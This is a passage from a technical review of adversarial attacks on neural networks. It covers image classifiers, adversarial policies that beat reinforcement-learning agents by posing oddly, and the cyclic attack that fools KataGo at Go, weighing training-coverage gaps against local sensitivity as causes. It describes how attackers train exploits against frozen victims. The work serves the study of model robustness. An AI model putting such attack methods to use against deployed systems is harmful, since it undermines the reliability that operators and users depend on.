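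Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, challenge the off-manifold view more directly. Like Stutz and colleagues, they created adversarial images by changing the settings of image generators. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary network's accuracy fell to 5.4% under a standard pixel attack and 3.4% under the generator attack. A network adversarially trained against pixel attacks had 50.2% accuracy under the pixel attack and 8.5% under the generator attack. They conclude that on-manifold attacks succeed more often.

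But the comparison is uneven because, as Xiao and colleagues acknowledge, a small change to a generator's settings can greatly change the image. Their results for ordinary networks also vary between datasets. The pixel attack was stronger on handwritten digits (3.9% accuracy against 10.7%) and very slightly stronger on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs (0.00% against 0.26%).

### Steeper directions, or just more of them?

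Shamir and colleagues limited the size of pixel changes and compared attacks that could move only along an estimated manifold with attacks that could move only away from it. Attacks that moved away from the manifold needed changes only 1% to 3% larger than unrestricted attacks did, while attacks that moved along it needed much larger changes.

| Images | Directions in total | Directions along the manifold | Size of on-manifold change, relative to unrestricted attack | Ratio expected if all directions were equally steep |
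|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 784 | 16 | 3.6 | 7.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 128 | 6.2 | 4.9 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 3,584 | 5.7 | 6.5 |

The last column gives the ratio expected if a network is equally steep in all $n$ directions. Near an image, a network behaves roughly like a weighted sum, so each direction an attacker can use adds to the effect. An attacker limited to $k$ directions then needs a change $\sqrt{n/k}$ times as large for the same effect. The measured ratio was higher than this only on CIFAR-10. Networks may therefore be no steeper in a typical direction off the manifold than in one along it, and the off-manifold directions dominate mainly because there are so many of them.

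Another experiment by Xiao and colleagues supports this reading. They identified the 500 directions in which CIFAR-10 images vary most and the 500 in which they vary least, then tested attacks of equal size confined to each set. An ordinary network's accuracy fell to 12% in the high-variation directions and 22% in the low-variation ones. With all 3,072 directions available, it fell to about 5%. If networks were most sensitive in directions where training data hardly vary, attacks in the low-variation directions should have reduced accuracy more than attacks in the high-variation ones.

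Neither experiment used the true manifold. Moving a photograph along the main directions of variation can produce a blend unlike anything a camera would record. The estimate Shamir and colleagues used was also rough. Their rebuilt CIFAR-10 pictures differed from the originals by 7.88 on average, while an attack needed a change of only about 0.3 by the same measure.

### Mistakes that a person might forgive

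Kindermans and Staats avoided having to estimate the manifold by generating pictures of curves and training a network to decide whether each curve crosses itself. A computer can work out the right answer for any curve, so they could recheck it after every on-manifold change. They could also estimate how far each curve was from one with a different answer, which measures difficulty independently of the network.

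A network trained on more than 66 million pictures, with none repeated, got 98.75% of new pictures right. More than half of its mistakes were on curves extremely close to the true dividing line between the classes, though only 6% of all pictures were that close. Kindermans and Staats call mistakes on such hard cases excusable.

After training on 66 million examples, the network still had 94.8% accuracy under the strongest on-manifold attack, which used curves that were harder than average. A pixel attack that was very hard to see lowered accuracy to 12.9%, and the network often failed on curves with an obvious crossing. Training had therefore made the network very reliable on the manifold but left it highly vulnerable to small changes that moved images off it.

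Kindermans and Staats then added random noise to every training picture, which spread the training data into the space around the manifold. The new network kept 92.8% accuracy under the same pixel attack, and its remaining mistakes were mostly on hard curves. They calculated that leaving the manifold accounts for 92% of the successful pixel attacks.

This is the best evidence for the coverage explanation, because most of the failures disappeared once the added data filled the region where they occurred. But training on noisy pictures also reduces local sensitivity, and some sensitivity remained after the gap was filled. Deliberately chosen changes still did much more damage than random noise of the same size, even though both were well within the range of the training noise.

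### Fragile patterns in familiar data

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues instead that the weakness comes from patterns that training covers well. Photographs of cats, for example, may share faint patterns that people can't see but that reliably distinguish them from photographs of dogs. Training a network only for accuracy encourages it to use these patterns, and an attacker can reverse them with a tiny change to the image.

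Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any number $f(x)$ computed from an image. With two classes labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robustly useful if it still agrees after the worst allowed change $\delta$:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta}\, y f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0.$$

A non-robust feature is useful but fails the robustness condition.

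Their main experiment tests whether adversarial changes contain such features. For each CIFAR-10 training picture, they chose a class at random, altered the picture slightly until a trained network assigned it to that class, and relabelled it with that class. To a person, the new collection looks like the old pictures with random labels. But a new network trained only on this collection correctly classified 63.3% of the unaltered test pictures, where guessing would get 10%.

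In a stricter version, every picture of one class received the same wrong label, so the visible shapes consistently pointed to the wrong answer. The second network reached 43.7% accuracy on real pictures. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated both versions and got 62.0% and 33.4%. If the changes had exploited only meaningless quirks of the first network, the second network should have learned nothing useful about real pictures.

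A picture with a dog's shape and a cat's faint pattern probably never occurred in training, so it lies in a coverage gap on this account too. But the network relies on the pattern there because training taught it to, not because data happened to be missing. More photographs in which shape and pattern agree would only strengthen that reliance. Weakening it would require training pictures in which the two disagree, which adversarial training provides.

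### Objections to the feature account

Wallace showed in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (2019) that a network can learn to classify real pictures from a training set of unaltered pictures that are all mislabelled. He sees the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues as one case of learning from another model's errors. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019) that such errors pass on real features. A model that links green backgrounds with frogs may label a horse in a field as a frog. A new network trained on that label learns to link green with frogs, which helps it recognise real frogs.

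Shamir and colleagues give a geometric explanation of the same experiment. The attack moves each picture a short distance across the first network's boundary. The second network's boundary moves close to these shifted pictures, then bends to fit their new labels, and ends up near the first network's boundary. The second network therefore classifies many of the original pictures correctly. They add that this doesn't necessarily contradict the feature account, and the experiment alone can't distinguish between the two explanations.

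The transfer of attacks between networks is harder to explain with the geometric model. If a harmful slope were left over from random starting weights, a separately trained network would have different slopes, and the same attack should usually fail on it. Shamir and colleagues list transfer as the main question their model leaves open. Shared features would explain transfer more easily. Ilyas and colleagues found that transferred attacks most often fooled the network designs that learned most from the relabelled pictures.

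But not every attack transfers. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) built adversarial examples that fooled one network but not ten others trained the same way. These examples fooled a new network 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for standard adversarial examples. When he repeated the stricter relabelling experiment with them, the new network got 2.5% of ordinary test pictures right, so the changes carried no useful features.

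Nakkiran also made a task with no fragile features. The pictures are all black or all white, with slight pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple rule would still classify them correctly after changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. A network trained until it had memorised the wrong labels could be made to misclassify almost every picture with changes of 0.01. Stopping after one pass through the data produced a robust network. This resembles the earlier toy case of a mislabelled example in well-covered data. Engstrom and colleagues accept that such faults exist, and say they never claimed that features explain every adversarial example. They argue that removing these faults would not be enough to eliminate adversarial examples.

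Researchers also disagree about what the fragile features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many are small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful they are, arguing that a network should be able to learn good general-purpose descriptions of images from truly useful features alone.

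Crawford and colleagues tried to measure how common each kind of failure is. They attacked one network and checked whether four others, trained from different random starts, also registered a large change in the picture. If the others registered almost none, the attack had probably exploited a quirk of that one network. On CIFAR-10, about 40% of successful attacks on an ordinary network were of this kind when each pixel could change by up to 3/255, but only 0.2% were at 8/255. Apparently, very small changes can exploit quirks, while larger changes let the attack reverse features that all the networks share.

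The two kinds also respond differently to small edits. Crawford and colleagues slightly cropped, rotated or recoloured adversarial pictures, as they had the training pictures. Standard adversarial examples kept their wrong label 95% of the time, but 86% of those built specifically to avoid transferring returned to the right label. These latter failures behave like the narrow dips that mislabelled examples cause.

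A smoother network would help against attacks that exploit its quirks, but not against those that exploit shared features. Crawford and colleagues tested a training method that favours networks whose loss stays low when their weights change slightly. At a perturbation size of 3/255, the method cut the share of quirk-based attacks from about 40% to 16%. But the average change needed to reverse shared features stayed at 0.38, compared with 1.61 after adversarial training.

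These figures rely on transfer to identify features. If all five networks had the same harmful slope in a direction in which the data never vary, the method would count it as a shared feature. This probably doesn't explain most of the transferable attacks, because in the relabelling experiments, training on the relabelled images improves accuracy on real pictures. At least some failures under tiny changes therefore come from what networks learned from common data, and calling them coverage gaps obscures their cause.

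### How much data would it take?

More data can improve robustness even when the training data already vary in every direction. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell cite a proof by Schmidt and colleagues (2018) that, in a simple problem with Gaussian noise and $d$ input dimensions, a robust classifier can need about $\sqrt{d}$ times as many examples as an ordinary one.

Suppose there are two classes of pictures, each with a template of 10,000 values that are either +1 or −1. One template is the other with every sign flipped. Each picture is its class's template plus noise with a standard deviation of 5 in every value. A learner with a single example can use it as a template, multiplying it by a new picture value by value and adding up the results. The true templates contribute 10,000 to the total if the two pictures share a class and −10,000 if they don't. The noise typically shifts the total by about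 2,600, so the sign of the total almost always gives the right class.

Suppose an attacker can shift every value by 0.5, a tenth of the noise. The learner's copy of the template is mostly noise, and its values have an average size of about 4. The attack can therefore move the total by about $0.5 \times 4 \times 10{,}000 = 20{,}000$, which reverses the sign. If the learner averages 25 examples instead, the noise in its template falls from 5 to 1, and the attack moves the total by less than 6,000, which is too little to reverse the sign.

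The number of examples needed grows with the square of the noise. The most noise that a one-example learner can tolerate grows with the fourth root of $d$, so at that noise level the number of examples needed grows with $\sqrt{d}$. Attacked pictures are still very unusual, because natural noise would almost never push every value in the harmful direction at once. But the noise varies in all 10,000 directions, and more pictures with that noise make the learner robust. The curve pictures had no pixel noise, which may be why 66 million of them did so little against pixel attacks.

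Adversarial training also needs more data. On the letter pictures, Stutz and colleagues found that it took 1.5 to 2 times as many training pictures to match standard training's accuracy on unperturbed pictures. They explain that the network has to learn to handle seemingly random noise patterns as well as the letters.

Image generators can supply extra examples, but the benefit depends on where those examples lie. Stutz and colleagues found that training networks on on-manifold attacks improved accuracy on ordinary test pictures, especially when there were few real training pictures. The improvement was smaller when the generator matched the data poorly. In tests by Xiao and colleagues on handwritten digits, a network trained on generator attacks kept 96.8% accuracy against further generator attacks but only 2.1% against pixel attacks. Training on both kinds gave about 96% against each on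 the digits, but on CIFAR-10 it gave only 28.5% against generator attacks and 49.8% against pixel attacks.

Larger images make the space around the manifold harder to fill with training data. When Kindermans and Staats doubled the width and height of their curve pictures, the noise-trained network's accuracy under a pixel attack of the same per-pixel strength fell from 92.8% to 88.5%. The on-manifold attack became even weaker, leaving accuracy at 98.6%. Kindermans and Staats do not expect noise training to scale indefinitely, because the volume that the training data must fill grows exponentially as the allowed changes get larger.

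## Do adversarial opponents win merely by being unfamiliar?

Adding noise to an image can move it off the data manifold, but an opponent in a shared environment can only move its own body, so everything the victim observes is physically possible. In *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning*, Gleave (2020) describes such observations as "on the manifold of naturally occurring data". They can still be off-distribution, because a victim trained through self-play meets only a few kinds of opponent. If any strange opponent could make an agent fail, limited training coverage would explain the failure, and the attacker would hardly need training. The 2019 study *Adversarial Policies* tested this idea.

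### Winning without standing up

Gleave and colleagues attacked agents that a team at OpenAI had trained for games in a physics simulator. In You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. In Kick and Defend, a kicker takes a penalty against a goalkeeper, who has to stay near the goal. In the two sumo games, a player wins by staying upright after its opponent has fallen. The players are humanoid robots in every game except one of the sumo games, which uses four-legged "ants". Each agent observes the positions, velocities and contact forces of its own joints, and the positions of its opponent's joints.

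The victims had trained in pairs for between 680 million and 1,360 million time steps, each against randomly chosen older versions of its opponent. The attackers started from random weights and trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many. They learned with PPO, the method used to train most of the agents in the relay experiments, and received a reward only at the end of each game, which was positive for a win and negative for a loss or a tie. Nothing in this reward encouraged odd behaviour. Gleave and colleagues trained five attackers per victim and kept the best. Training against one victim took about eight hours on four processor cores.

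In You Shall Not Pass, the attacker drops to the ground and lies with its limbs contorted. It never stands up or touches the runner, yet it won 86% of games, compared with 47% for a normal blocker. The attacking goalkeeper also wriggles on the ground and doesn't try to block the ball. The kicker fails to kick properly and sometimes falls over.

In sumo, a player who lies down loses, so the attacker learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One humanoid victim usually fell over while trying to tackle it, but the attacker beat the other two less often than the best normal opponent did.

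### Random and motionless opponents

Gleave and colleagues tested whether being unfamiliar was enough to win by matching the same victims against two untrained opponents. One took random actions, and the other applied no force to its joints.

| Game | Random or motionless opponent wins | Trained attacker wins |
|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass | Under 1% | 86% |
| Kick and Defend | 30% to 50% | More than normal goalkeepers, against most victims |
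| Sumo, humanoids | Under 1% | 87%, 63% and 44% (three victims) |
| Sumo, ants | Under 1% | At most 12% |

Gleave and colleagues conclude that being off-distribution is not enough to explain the attacker's success, because most victims cope with typical off-distribution observations.

The games don't support this conclusion equally well. In humanoid sumo, an opponent that moves at random soon falls over and loses however the victim reacts, so its low win rate is weak evidence about the victim. In Kick and Defend, the goalkeeper wins by default whenever the kicker fails to score. The kickers may have missed anyway in the 30% to 50% of games that the goalkeepers won, or the unfamiliar goalkeepers may have disrupted the kickers' play.

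You Shall Not Pass gives the clearest comparison. The blocker also wins by default in this game, so it would benefit from any confusion it caused, but the runner still got past the untrained blockers more than 99% of the time. This evidence comes from a single victim, because the OpenAI team had released only one runner.

### Hiding the attacker from its victim

Gleave and colleagues then kept the runner from seeing its opponent's movements. They replaced the opponent's joint positions in the runner's input with fixed values typical of the start of a game, and left the network's weights unchanged.

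Blindfolding the runner made it worse against a normal blocker, whose win rate rose from 47% to 78%. But the blindfolded runner beat the attacker in 99% of games, so the attacker wins through what the runner sees rather than by getting in its way. The trend was similar in the other games.

The blindfold provides a second test of unfamiliarity. The blindfolded runner saw only a blocker frozen in its starting pose, even while running past it, which is a very unusual sight. Yet the runner almost always reached the line when nothing blocked its path.

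No runner is best against every blocker, because the sighted runner does better against normal blockers and the blindfolded one does better against the attacker. Relationships like this, in which strategies beat each other in a circle as in rock-paper-scissors, are called non-transitive. Self-play works best when beating the current opponent also means beating weaker ones, and Gleave suggests that the victims may be vulnerable because this condition does not hold.

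### How unusual the victim's network activity looks

The runner's success against untrained blockers matters only if those blockers really were unfamiliar to it. Gleave and colleagues measured this inside the victims' networks. At each time step they recorded the activity of two layers of 64 units, which gives a list $h$ of 128 numbers. They collected 20,000 such lists while a victim played one normal opponent, then fitted a Gaussian mixture to them:

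$$p(h) = \sum_{k=1}^{20} w_k\,\mathcal{N}(h;\,\mu_k,\,\Sigma_k).$$

This model represents normal activity as 20 overlapping clouds, each with a weight $w_k$, a centre $\mu_k$ and a shape $\Sigma_k$. New activity has a high likelihood if it falls where the clouds are dense.

Activity was least likely during games against the attacker and only slightly more likely against the random opponent. Activity against other normal opponents was almost as likely as a fresh sample from the original games, except in humanoid sumo, where it was as unlikely as activity against the random opponent.

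In the blocking game, then, two opponents that were about equally unfamiliar by this measure had very different success. But in an interview on Filan's AI research podcast (2020), Gleave called activity against the random opponent "much more likely" than activity against the attacker. A gap that large would weaken the argument, because the attacker might then win simply by being less familiar. The paper's wording supports only a slight difference.

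The measurement may exaggerate how strange the attacker looks. A victim's network also responds to the victim's own body, and a runner's joints take up unusual positions once it starts to fall. Some of the unusual activity could therefore be a result of the failure rather than its cause. The runner rarely failed against the random opponent, so this problem hardly affects that comparison.

### What the comparison leaves open

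These results count against the simplest coverage explanation, in which any unfamiliar opponent makes the victim fail. They don't rule out a gap in training coverage, because a network may respond well to most states that were rare in training and badly to a few.

Suppose one unfamiliar pose in 10,000 makes a runner fall, and a random opponent passes through 50 unrelated poses in a game. The opponent would win about 0.5% of its games. An attacker trained to win could find a harmful pose and adopt it in every game.

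The random opponent may also be a poor sample of unfamiliar behaviour. It picks new forces at every time step, and these partly cancel out, so its limbs probably jitter within a limited range of positions. Gleave and colleagues also mapped the network activity with t-SNE, a method that plots similar points close together in two dimensions. The attacker, the random opponent and the normal opponent formed clearly separate groups, so the attacker and the random opponent can differ from each other even if they are equally far from normal play.

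Likelihood under the Gaussian mixture is also only a rough measure of training coverage. Gleave and colleagues fitted the mixture to games against one fully trained opponent, but the victims had also trained against older versions. Agents tend to flail early in training, so the victims may have learned to handle flailing opponents before their activity was recorded. The humanoid sumo result suggests the same weakness, since the measure couldn't distinguish a competent wrestler with a different style from one acting randomly.

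Gleave told Filan that when his team started the attack from a normal, fully trained opponent instead of random weights, further training didn't improve the opponent. This also favours a coverage gap, because if the victims' decisions were unstable around familiar opponents, small changes to a normal opponent's movements should have been a promising start. The successful behaviour apparently lies far from ordinary play, although the training method may have got stuck.

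His best guess about the mechanism involves both explanations. A kicker might learn that the way a goalkeeper faces predicts which way it will dive, and step the other way. A goalkeeper that twists its limbs into an extreme position could push this signal far beyond its usual range, and the kicker would then respond so strongly that it lost its balance. The kicker's response is sensible against familiar goalkeepers, but it would fail here because it grows sharply with the signal and nothing in training limited it at extreme values.

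Testing small changes to the attacker's pose would show how narrow the harmful region is. If most nearby poses left the runner standing, the failure would look like local sensitivity inside a coverage gap. If most of them also made it fall, the gap alone would be a better explanation. Gleave and colleagues did not run this test. However, the victims choose their actions partly at random, so games vary. An attacker that still wins 86% of them is probably not relying on one exact pose.

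### Bodies with more joints

Gleave and colleagues also asked whether victims are easier to attack when the attacker controls more of their input. The attacker's pose adds 15 numbers to the victim's input when the attacker has an ant body and 24 when it has a humanoid one. In sumo, the attacker won at most 12% of games with ant bodies, but 44% to 87% with humanoid ones.

Both explanations predict an effect in this direction. The square-root rule for weighted sums implies only a small increase in input sensitivity, with a change of fixed overall size having about 1.26 times as much effect on a humanoid's 24 inputs as on an ant's 15. The number of possible poses grows much faster. If each number describing a pose had ten distinguishable settings, a humanoid would have a billion times as many poses as an ant, so the same amount of training would cover a far smaller fraction of them.

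But Gleave told Filan that ants are also physically more stable than humanoids, a difference that also showed in the relay experiments, which had no attacker. Filan suggested matching an ant attacker against a humanoid victim, which would separate the effect of the attacker's dimensions from that of the victim's stability.

*Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (Czempin and Gleave, 2022) came closer to a controlled test. In its version of the game Simple Push, two agents move around a plane with two landmarks. The defender knows which landmark is the target and tries to stay near it, while the aggressor has to work out the target by watching the defender. The standard attack failed in this game.

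Each agent could then send one of 50 meaningless tokens to the other at every step. The tokens did not affect movement or rewards, so the best policy would ignore them. An attacker in the defender's role now scored almost twice as much as the defender trained by self-play. In the aggressor's role, it did only slightly better than normal, even after training for twice as long as its victim. Attacks worked with channels of 50 or more tokens and failed with fewer than 25.

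The body and the task stayed the same, so the body's stability can't explain the difference. But larger channels also made training less stable, and Czempin and Gleave don't report which tokens the self-play agents sent. If the agents mostly sent a few tokens, the others were rare in training, like nonzero values of the toy agent's $z$. A larger channel would then both widen the gap in training coverage and give the attacker more inputs to exploit.

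### A robot that freezes

Lim and Soh (2022), in *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that a low-dimensional opponent, visible only as a point on a plane, can do a great deal of damage. Gleave had guessed that such an opponent would struggle to confuse a victim.

In Lim and Soh's experiment, a robot has to carry two boxes to a cart. A simulated human walks about on the other side of a road that neither may cross, so the human can't interfere. The robot's input includes the exact positions of everything that matters, and the human's position takes up just two numbers. Lim and Soh trained five robots alongside a human that took random steps, and each robot learned to score close to the maximum of 6. They then trained three attackers against each robot. The attacks lowered a robot's average score by as much as 126%, which is possible because a small penalty at every time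 step can make the score negative. Typically, the human loitered near the edge of the map and the robot stopped moving.

A human that takes independent random steps tends to stay near its starting point, so the robots had seldom encountered one at the edge of the map. Lim and Soh trained new robots alongside a human that walked in one direction for 5 to 15 steps before turning and so covered much more of the map. The attacks no longer worked, and the new robots averaged at least 5.27 against every attacker.

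This is some of the best evidence for a coverage gap in a shared environment. The new networks still gave weight to the human's position, so they hadn't become robust by ignoring it. Lim and Soh suggest that they learned to respond to it correctly through broad coverage. But the paper doesn't specify whether the attackers had trained against the new robots or only against the old ones, and attackers designed for the old robots might miss new weaknesses. It also doesn't report how the old robots performed beside the wandering human. If they froze then too, unfamiliarity alone would be enough to cause the failure. Otherwise, the failure would depend on particular positions or movements.

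Random variety that covers a two-dimensional map well may not be enough for a harder task. In *CoMaTrack* (2026), agents learned to follow a moving target in simulation. Training with random interference made them worse. Training against opponents that adapted to them raised their success rate to 92.1%, compared with 88.2% for an agent that had only imitated experts.

### Later explanations

Some later attacks are designed around one of the two explanations. In *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy* (2023), attackers earn rewards for reaching a wide variety of states or for drawing the victim away from its usual paths. In 2021, Wu, Guo, Wei and Xing instead targeted input sensitivity. According to *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), their attacker changes the input features to which the victim's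 actions are most sensitive. Either method could succeed against a victim with both faults, so success alone doesn't show which fault caused the failure.

A different explanation comes from game theory. Ma, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *SUB-PLAY*, showed that adversarial policies can beat teams of agents even when the attackers see only part of the environment. They argue that such policies exist because self-play can't guarantee an equilibrium in a limited amount of training, and a strategy that isn't in equilibrium is always exploitable. According to *DiffFP* (2025), training falls short partly because finding the best reply to an agent takes a lot of computation, so developers stop the search early and the agent practises against under-trained opponents.

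This account explains why some winning opponent should exist, but not what goes wrong inside the victim. A rock-paper-scissors player who always chooses rock is fully exploitable, even if they have met many opponents and don't react wrongly to small changes. The account also doesn't predict that an opponent could win by lying on the floor.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) attribute adversarial failure to the common practice of teaching an agent to stay safe and to win at the same time (*Turning Safety into Competence*). In their simulated game, two four-legged robots start at opposite ends of a small field and race to reach each other's line. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. They first trained a safety filter, which overrides actions likely to end in one of these failures, and then trained the robot to compete with the filter switched on.

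A robot's exploitability was measured by its worst result against a pool of trained opponents. Against robots trained with the safety filter, the strongest opponent won about 11 more games than it lost per 100, compared with 54 to 75 more against eight alternatives. Four of those alternatives used the same filter, but only after training. It made them safer but barely less exploitable, so preventing falls and collisions was not enough to protect them from trained opponents.

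Wu and colleagues explain that these robots had never learned to work with the filter, so it kept having to override the actions they proposed. They also observed that robots trained without a filter often learned to play timidly or move in stereotyped ways that particular opponents could exploit. Both observations fit the coverage explanation, since the robots had no practice with the filter's corrections and little variety in their own play. But the opponents in the pool had trained to play the game well, not to defeat one particular victim. An attacker trained specifically against the filtered robots, as in Gleave and colleagues' experiments, might find weaknesses in them too.

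The same team tested real robots against a person whose tactics the robots had not encountered in training. With ten trials in each role, the robot trained with the filter succeeded in 70% of trials as attacker and 70% as defender. Four robots trained without it succeeded in 0% to 50% as attackers and 0% to 60% as defenders. The training method evidently affects how well an agent copes with an unfamiliar opponent.

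Unfamiliarity also fails to explain the results of *When Actions Disappear* (2026), in which an attacker blocks some of the victim's available actions. In a family of simplified poker games, blocking actions the attacker chose did 2.2 times as much damage as blocking random ones in a game with 50 states, and 4.8 times as much in a game with 5,531. Extended training didn't help the victims recover. The attack removes choices at important moments, which could hurt even a perfect player, so it doesn't necessarily expose a fault in what the victim learned.

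Attacks on teams raise a similar problem. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that making one member of a cooperative team act at random can severely increase the team's failure rate. An attacker who takes over one member may therefore succeed just because the others have lost a partner. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* points out that, outside zero-sum games, an attacker can also ruin the result for both sides with an action that no victim could counter. Gleave and colleagues' blocking game does not have this problem, because the runner beat the same attacker when blindfolded, with its weights unchanged.

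## Does the cyclic attack on Go programs involve both causes?

The robot experiments did not show what about an opponent's pose made the victim fall. In the cyclic attack on Go programs, KataGo builds a large ring of stones around an enemy group, treats the ring as safe, and loses it. This failure is easier to diagnose because the misjudged group is visible on the board, and researchers can edit the board one stone at a time and recheck KataGo's evaluation.

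### Training the attacker

In the method Wang and colleagues call victim-play, the attacker plays against a frozen copy of KataGo and learns only from its own turns, since the aim is to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. When an AlphaZero-style program searches, it predicts its opponent's replies with its own network, which makes sense when the opponent is a copy of itself. The attacker instead predicts replies with KataGo's policy network. This takes little compute but is slightly inaccurate, because the real KataGo also searches before it moves. Another version uses more compute to run KataGo's search each time it predicts a reply.

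The attacker's network has 6 blocks of layers, compared with 40 in the KataGo network it attacked, and it started from random weights. A random player loses every game to KataGo, so the attacker could not have learned from the results alone. But KataGo's training method also makes the network predict things like who will own each point at the end, and these predictions can improve even in lost games. Wang and colleagues also used a curriculum of 28 stages, from an early, weak KataGo network without search to the strongest one at 131,072 visits. The attacker moved up once it was winning more than half its games, or 75% in the later stages. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

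### The pass attack

The first attacker that this method produced secured one corner and left scattered stones in the areas KataGo controlled, rather than using rings. KataGo, playing without search, passed because its network estimated that it was far ahead. The attacker then passed too, which ended the game. Under the automatic scoring rules, KataGo got no points for regions that still contained enemy stones. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed in 247 and lost all of them. On average, its network predicted a win by about 134 points when KataGo was one move away from losing by 86.

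Wang and colleagues suspect that these games were very different from anything in KataGo's self-play. Results with untrained opponents support this. An opponent that placed stones at random around the edge of the board won 45% of its games as White against the same network and every game against an older KataGo network. As few as 32 visits of search stopped the pass attack.

Wang and colleagues then patched KataGo. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, a web page that presents the team's games, the patch forbids passing until KataGo has no legal moves left outside its own territory. The first attacker lost all 1,000 of its games against the patched program. When the team repeated the training against the patched program, they got the cyclic attack. The untrained opponents hardly ever beat the patched program, so strange play alone doesn't expose the weakness with rings; an opponent has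 to be able to bring a ring about.

### A game against the cyclic attacker

The cyclic attack also works on KataGo without the patch. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games at 4,096 visits, 82% of 50 games at a million visits and 72% of 50 games at ten million. The attacker is otherwise a poor player. One of the researchers, a Go novice, beat the attacker by 36.5 and 65.5 points, and its rank settled at about novice level over more than 2,300 games against the public on a Go server.

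Wang and colleagues describe one of the attacker's wins against KataGo at 1,600 visits. The attacker opens badly, and KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 90% before move 10. At move 20 the attacker starts a small square group that any strong player would regard as dead. Elsewhere it plays near the edges and leaves the centre to KataGo. From move 74 it slowly surrounds the KataGo stones around the square group, which link up into a ring with enemy stones both inside and outside. KataGo could have saved the ring until move 189, using moves that a person with a few months' experience might find.

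KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring. The attacker's estimates are less confident and change more gradually, although it is by far the weaker player.

### Counting liberties around a ring

David Wu, KataGo's creator, knew that ring-shaped groups caused trouble before anyone had automated an attack. In a forum post that luigi quotes in *Ars Technica article about go*, Wu recalls that two independently trained programs, ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero, often misjudged such groups when he tested them a couple of years earlier.

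Wu's explanation starts from the design of the network. KataGo's network is convolutional, which means that in each layer every point on the board combines information from itself and its immediate neighbours. News of a distant stone mostly arrives by relay, one step at a time. Wu thinks the network learned to relay liberty counts along each group. A stone takes the count arriving from one side, adds its own liberties and passes the total to the other side. In symbols, the count that stone $i$ passes to its neighbour $j$ is

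$$m_{i\to j} = \ell_i + \sum_{k \in N(i),\, k \neq j} m_{k\to i},$$

where $\ell_i$ is the number of liberties next to stone $i$ and $N(i)$ is the set of stones in the group that touch it. A stone's estimate for the whole group is its own liberties plus all the incoming counts.

This works on a group that branches like a tree, because each liberty reaches each stone by exactly one route and every path ends at a tip, where there is nothing more to add, whereas paths around a ring never end. Even on a tree, empty points that touch two stones of the group would need a correction.

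Suppose Black has a ring of 20 stones with 5 liberties, each next to a different stone, and White's surrounding group has 7 liberties. White needs five moves to capture the ring and Black needs seven to capture the surrounding group, so Black has to rescue the ring or lose it. A ring stone with no liberties of its own receives one liberty count from the clockwise direction and one from the anticlockwise direction. After 19 steps, each count has passed through all the other stones and stands at 5. The network adds the two counts at that stone and gets 10, which is more than 7, so it judges the ring safe and KataGo plays elsewhere. Another full lap in each direction would raise the total to 20.

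If a white stone replaces a ring stone that has no liberties, the ring becomes a chain with two ends. The counts from the two sides then cover different stones, and the total is 5 again.

Small rings, such as the stones around a one-point eye, cause no difficulty because a few layers can take in the whole shape and such rings appear in practically every game. To count correctly around a large ring, the network would have to track which liberties it had already counted, which takes more of its capacity. Wu thinks there is little pressure to learn this, since he estimates that large rings whose survival is in doubt come up in fewer than 0.1% of natural games. Even then, the ring often has enough liberties or eyes to live, so the network reaches the right answer despite miscounting.

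Wu is more than 70% confident that this account is broadly right, even if some details are wrong. One possible problem, which Wang and colleagues note, is that a hand-written routine already gives KataGo's network liberty counts, so the network shouldn't need to count the liberties on the current board from scratch. But it still has to evaluate which eyes are real and how a fight will develop, and Wu's account applies to eyes as well as liberties. Wang and colleagues did not trace a double count inside the network, so Wu's explanation remains a hypothesis.

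### Evidence for a coverage gap

The first piece of evidence is how rare the attacker's rings are in ordinary games. The attacker builds a ring in nearly every game. The team's Go expert examined ten games that the attacker lost, and even in those it had built a ring or a ring with one stone missing. If such rings appear in under 0.1% of ordinary games, they are more than 1,000 times as common under attack as in training. This comparison is informative because it classifies positions by their shape rather than by whether KataGo fails on them.

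Even rare examples can add up over a long training run, however. The network that Wang and colleagues attacked had trained on about 56.6 million self-play games, and Wu's figure of 0.1% would amount to 56,600 of them. That figure is an expert's estimate of an upper limit, so the true number might be far lower. A count from KataGo's own training games would be better evidence. If the count were in the tens of thousands, the problem would be too little pressure to learn a harder rule rather than a lack of examples.

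The error also covers a family of positions. Wu reports that KataGo misjudges rings consistently, whether their liberties lie outside the ring or between the ring and the stones inside it. The attack needs no fixed sequence of moves, and it works on boards as small as 12 by 12. As long as the ring stays intact, most changes to a failing position leave the error in place. Most changes would correct it if the failures were narrow exceptions to otherwise sound judgement, like the one a mislabelled example causes.

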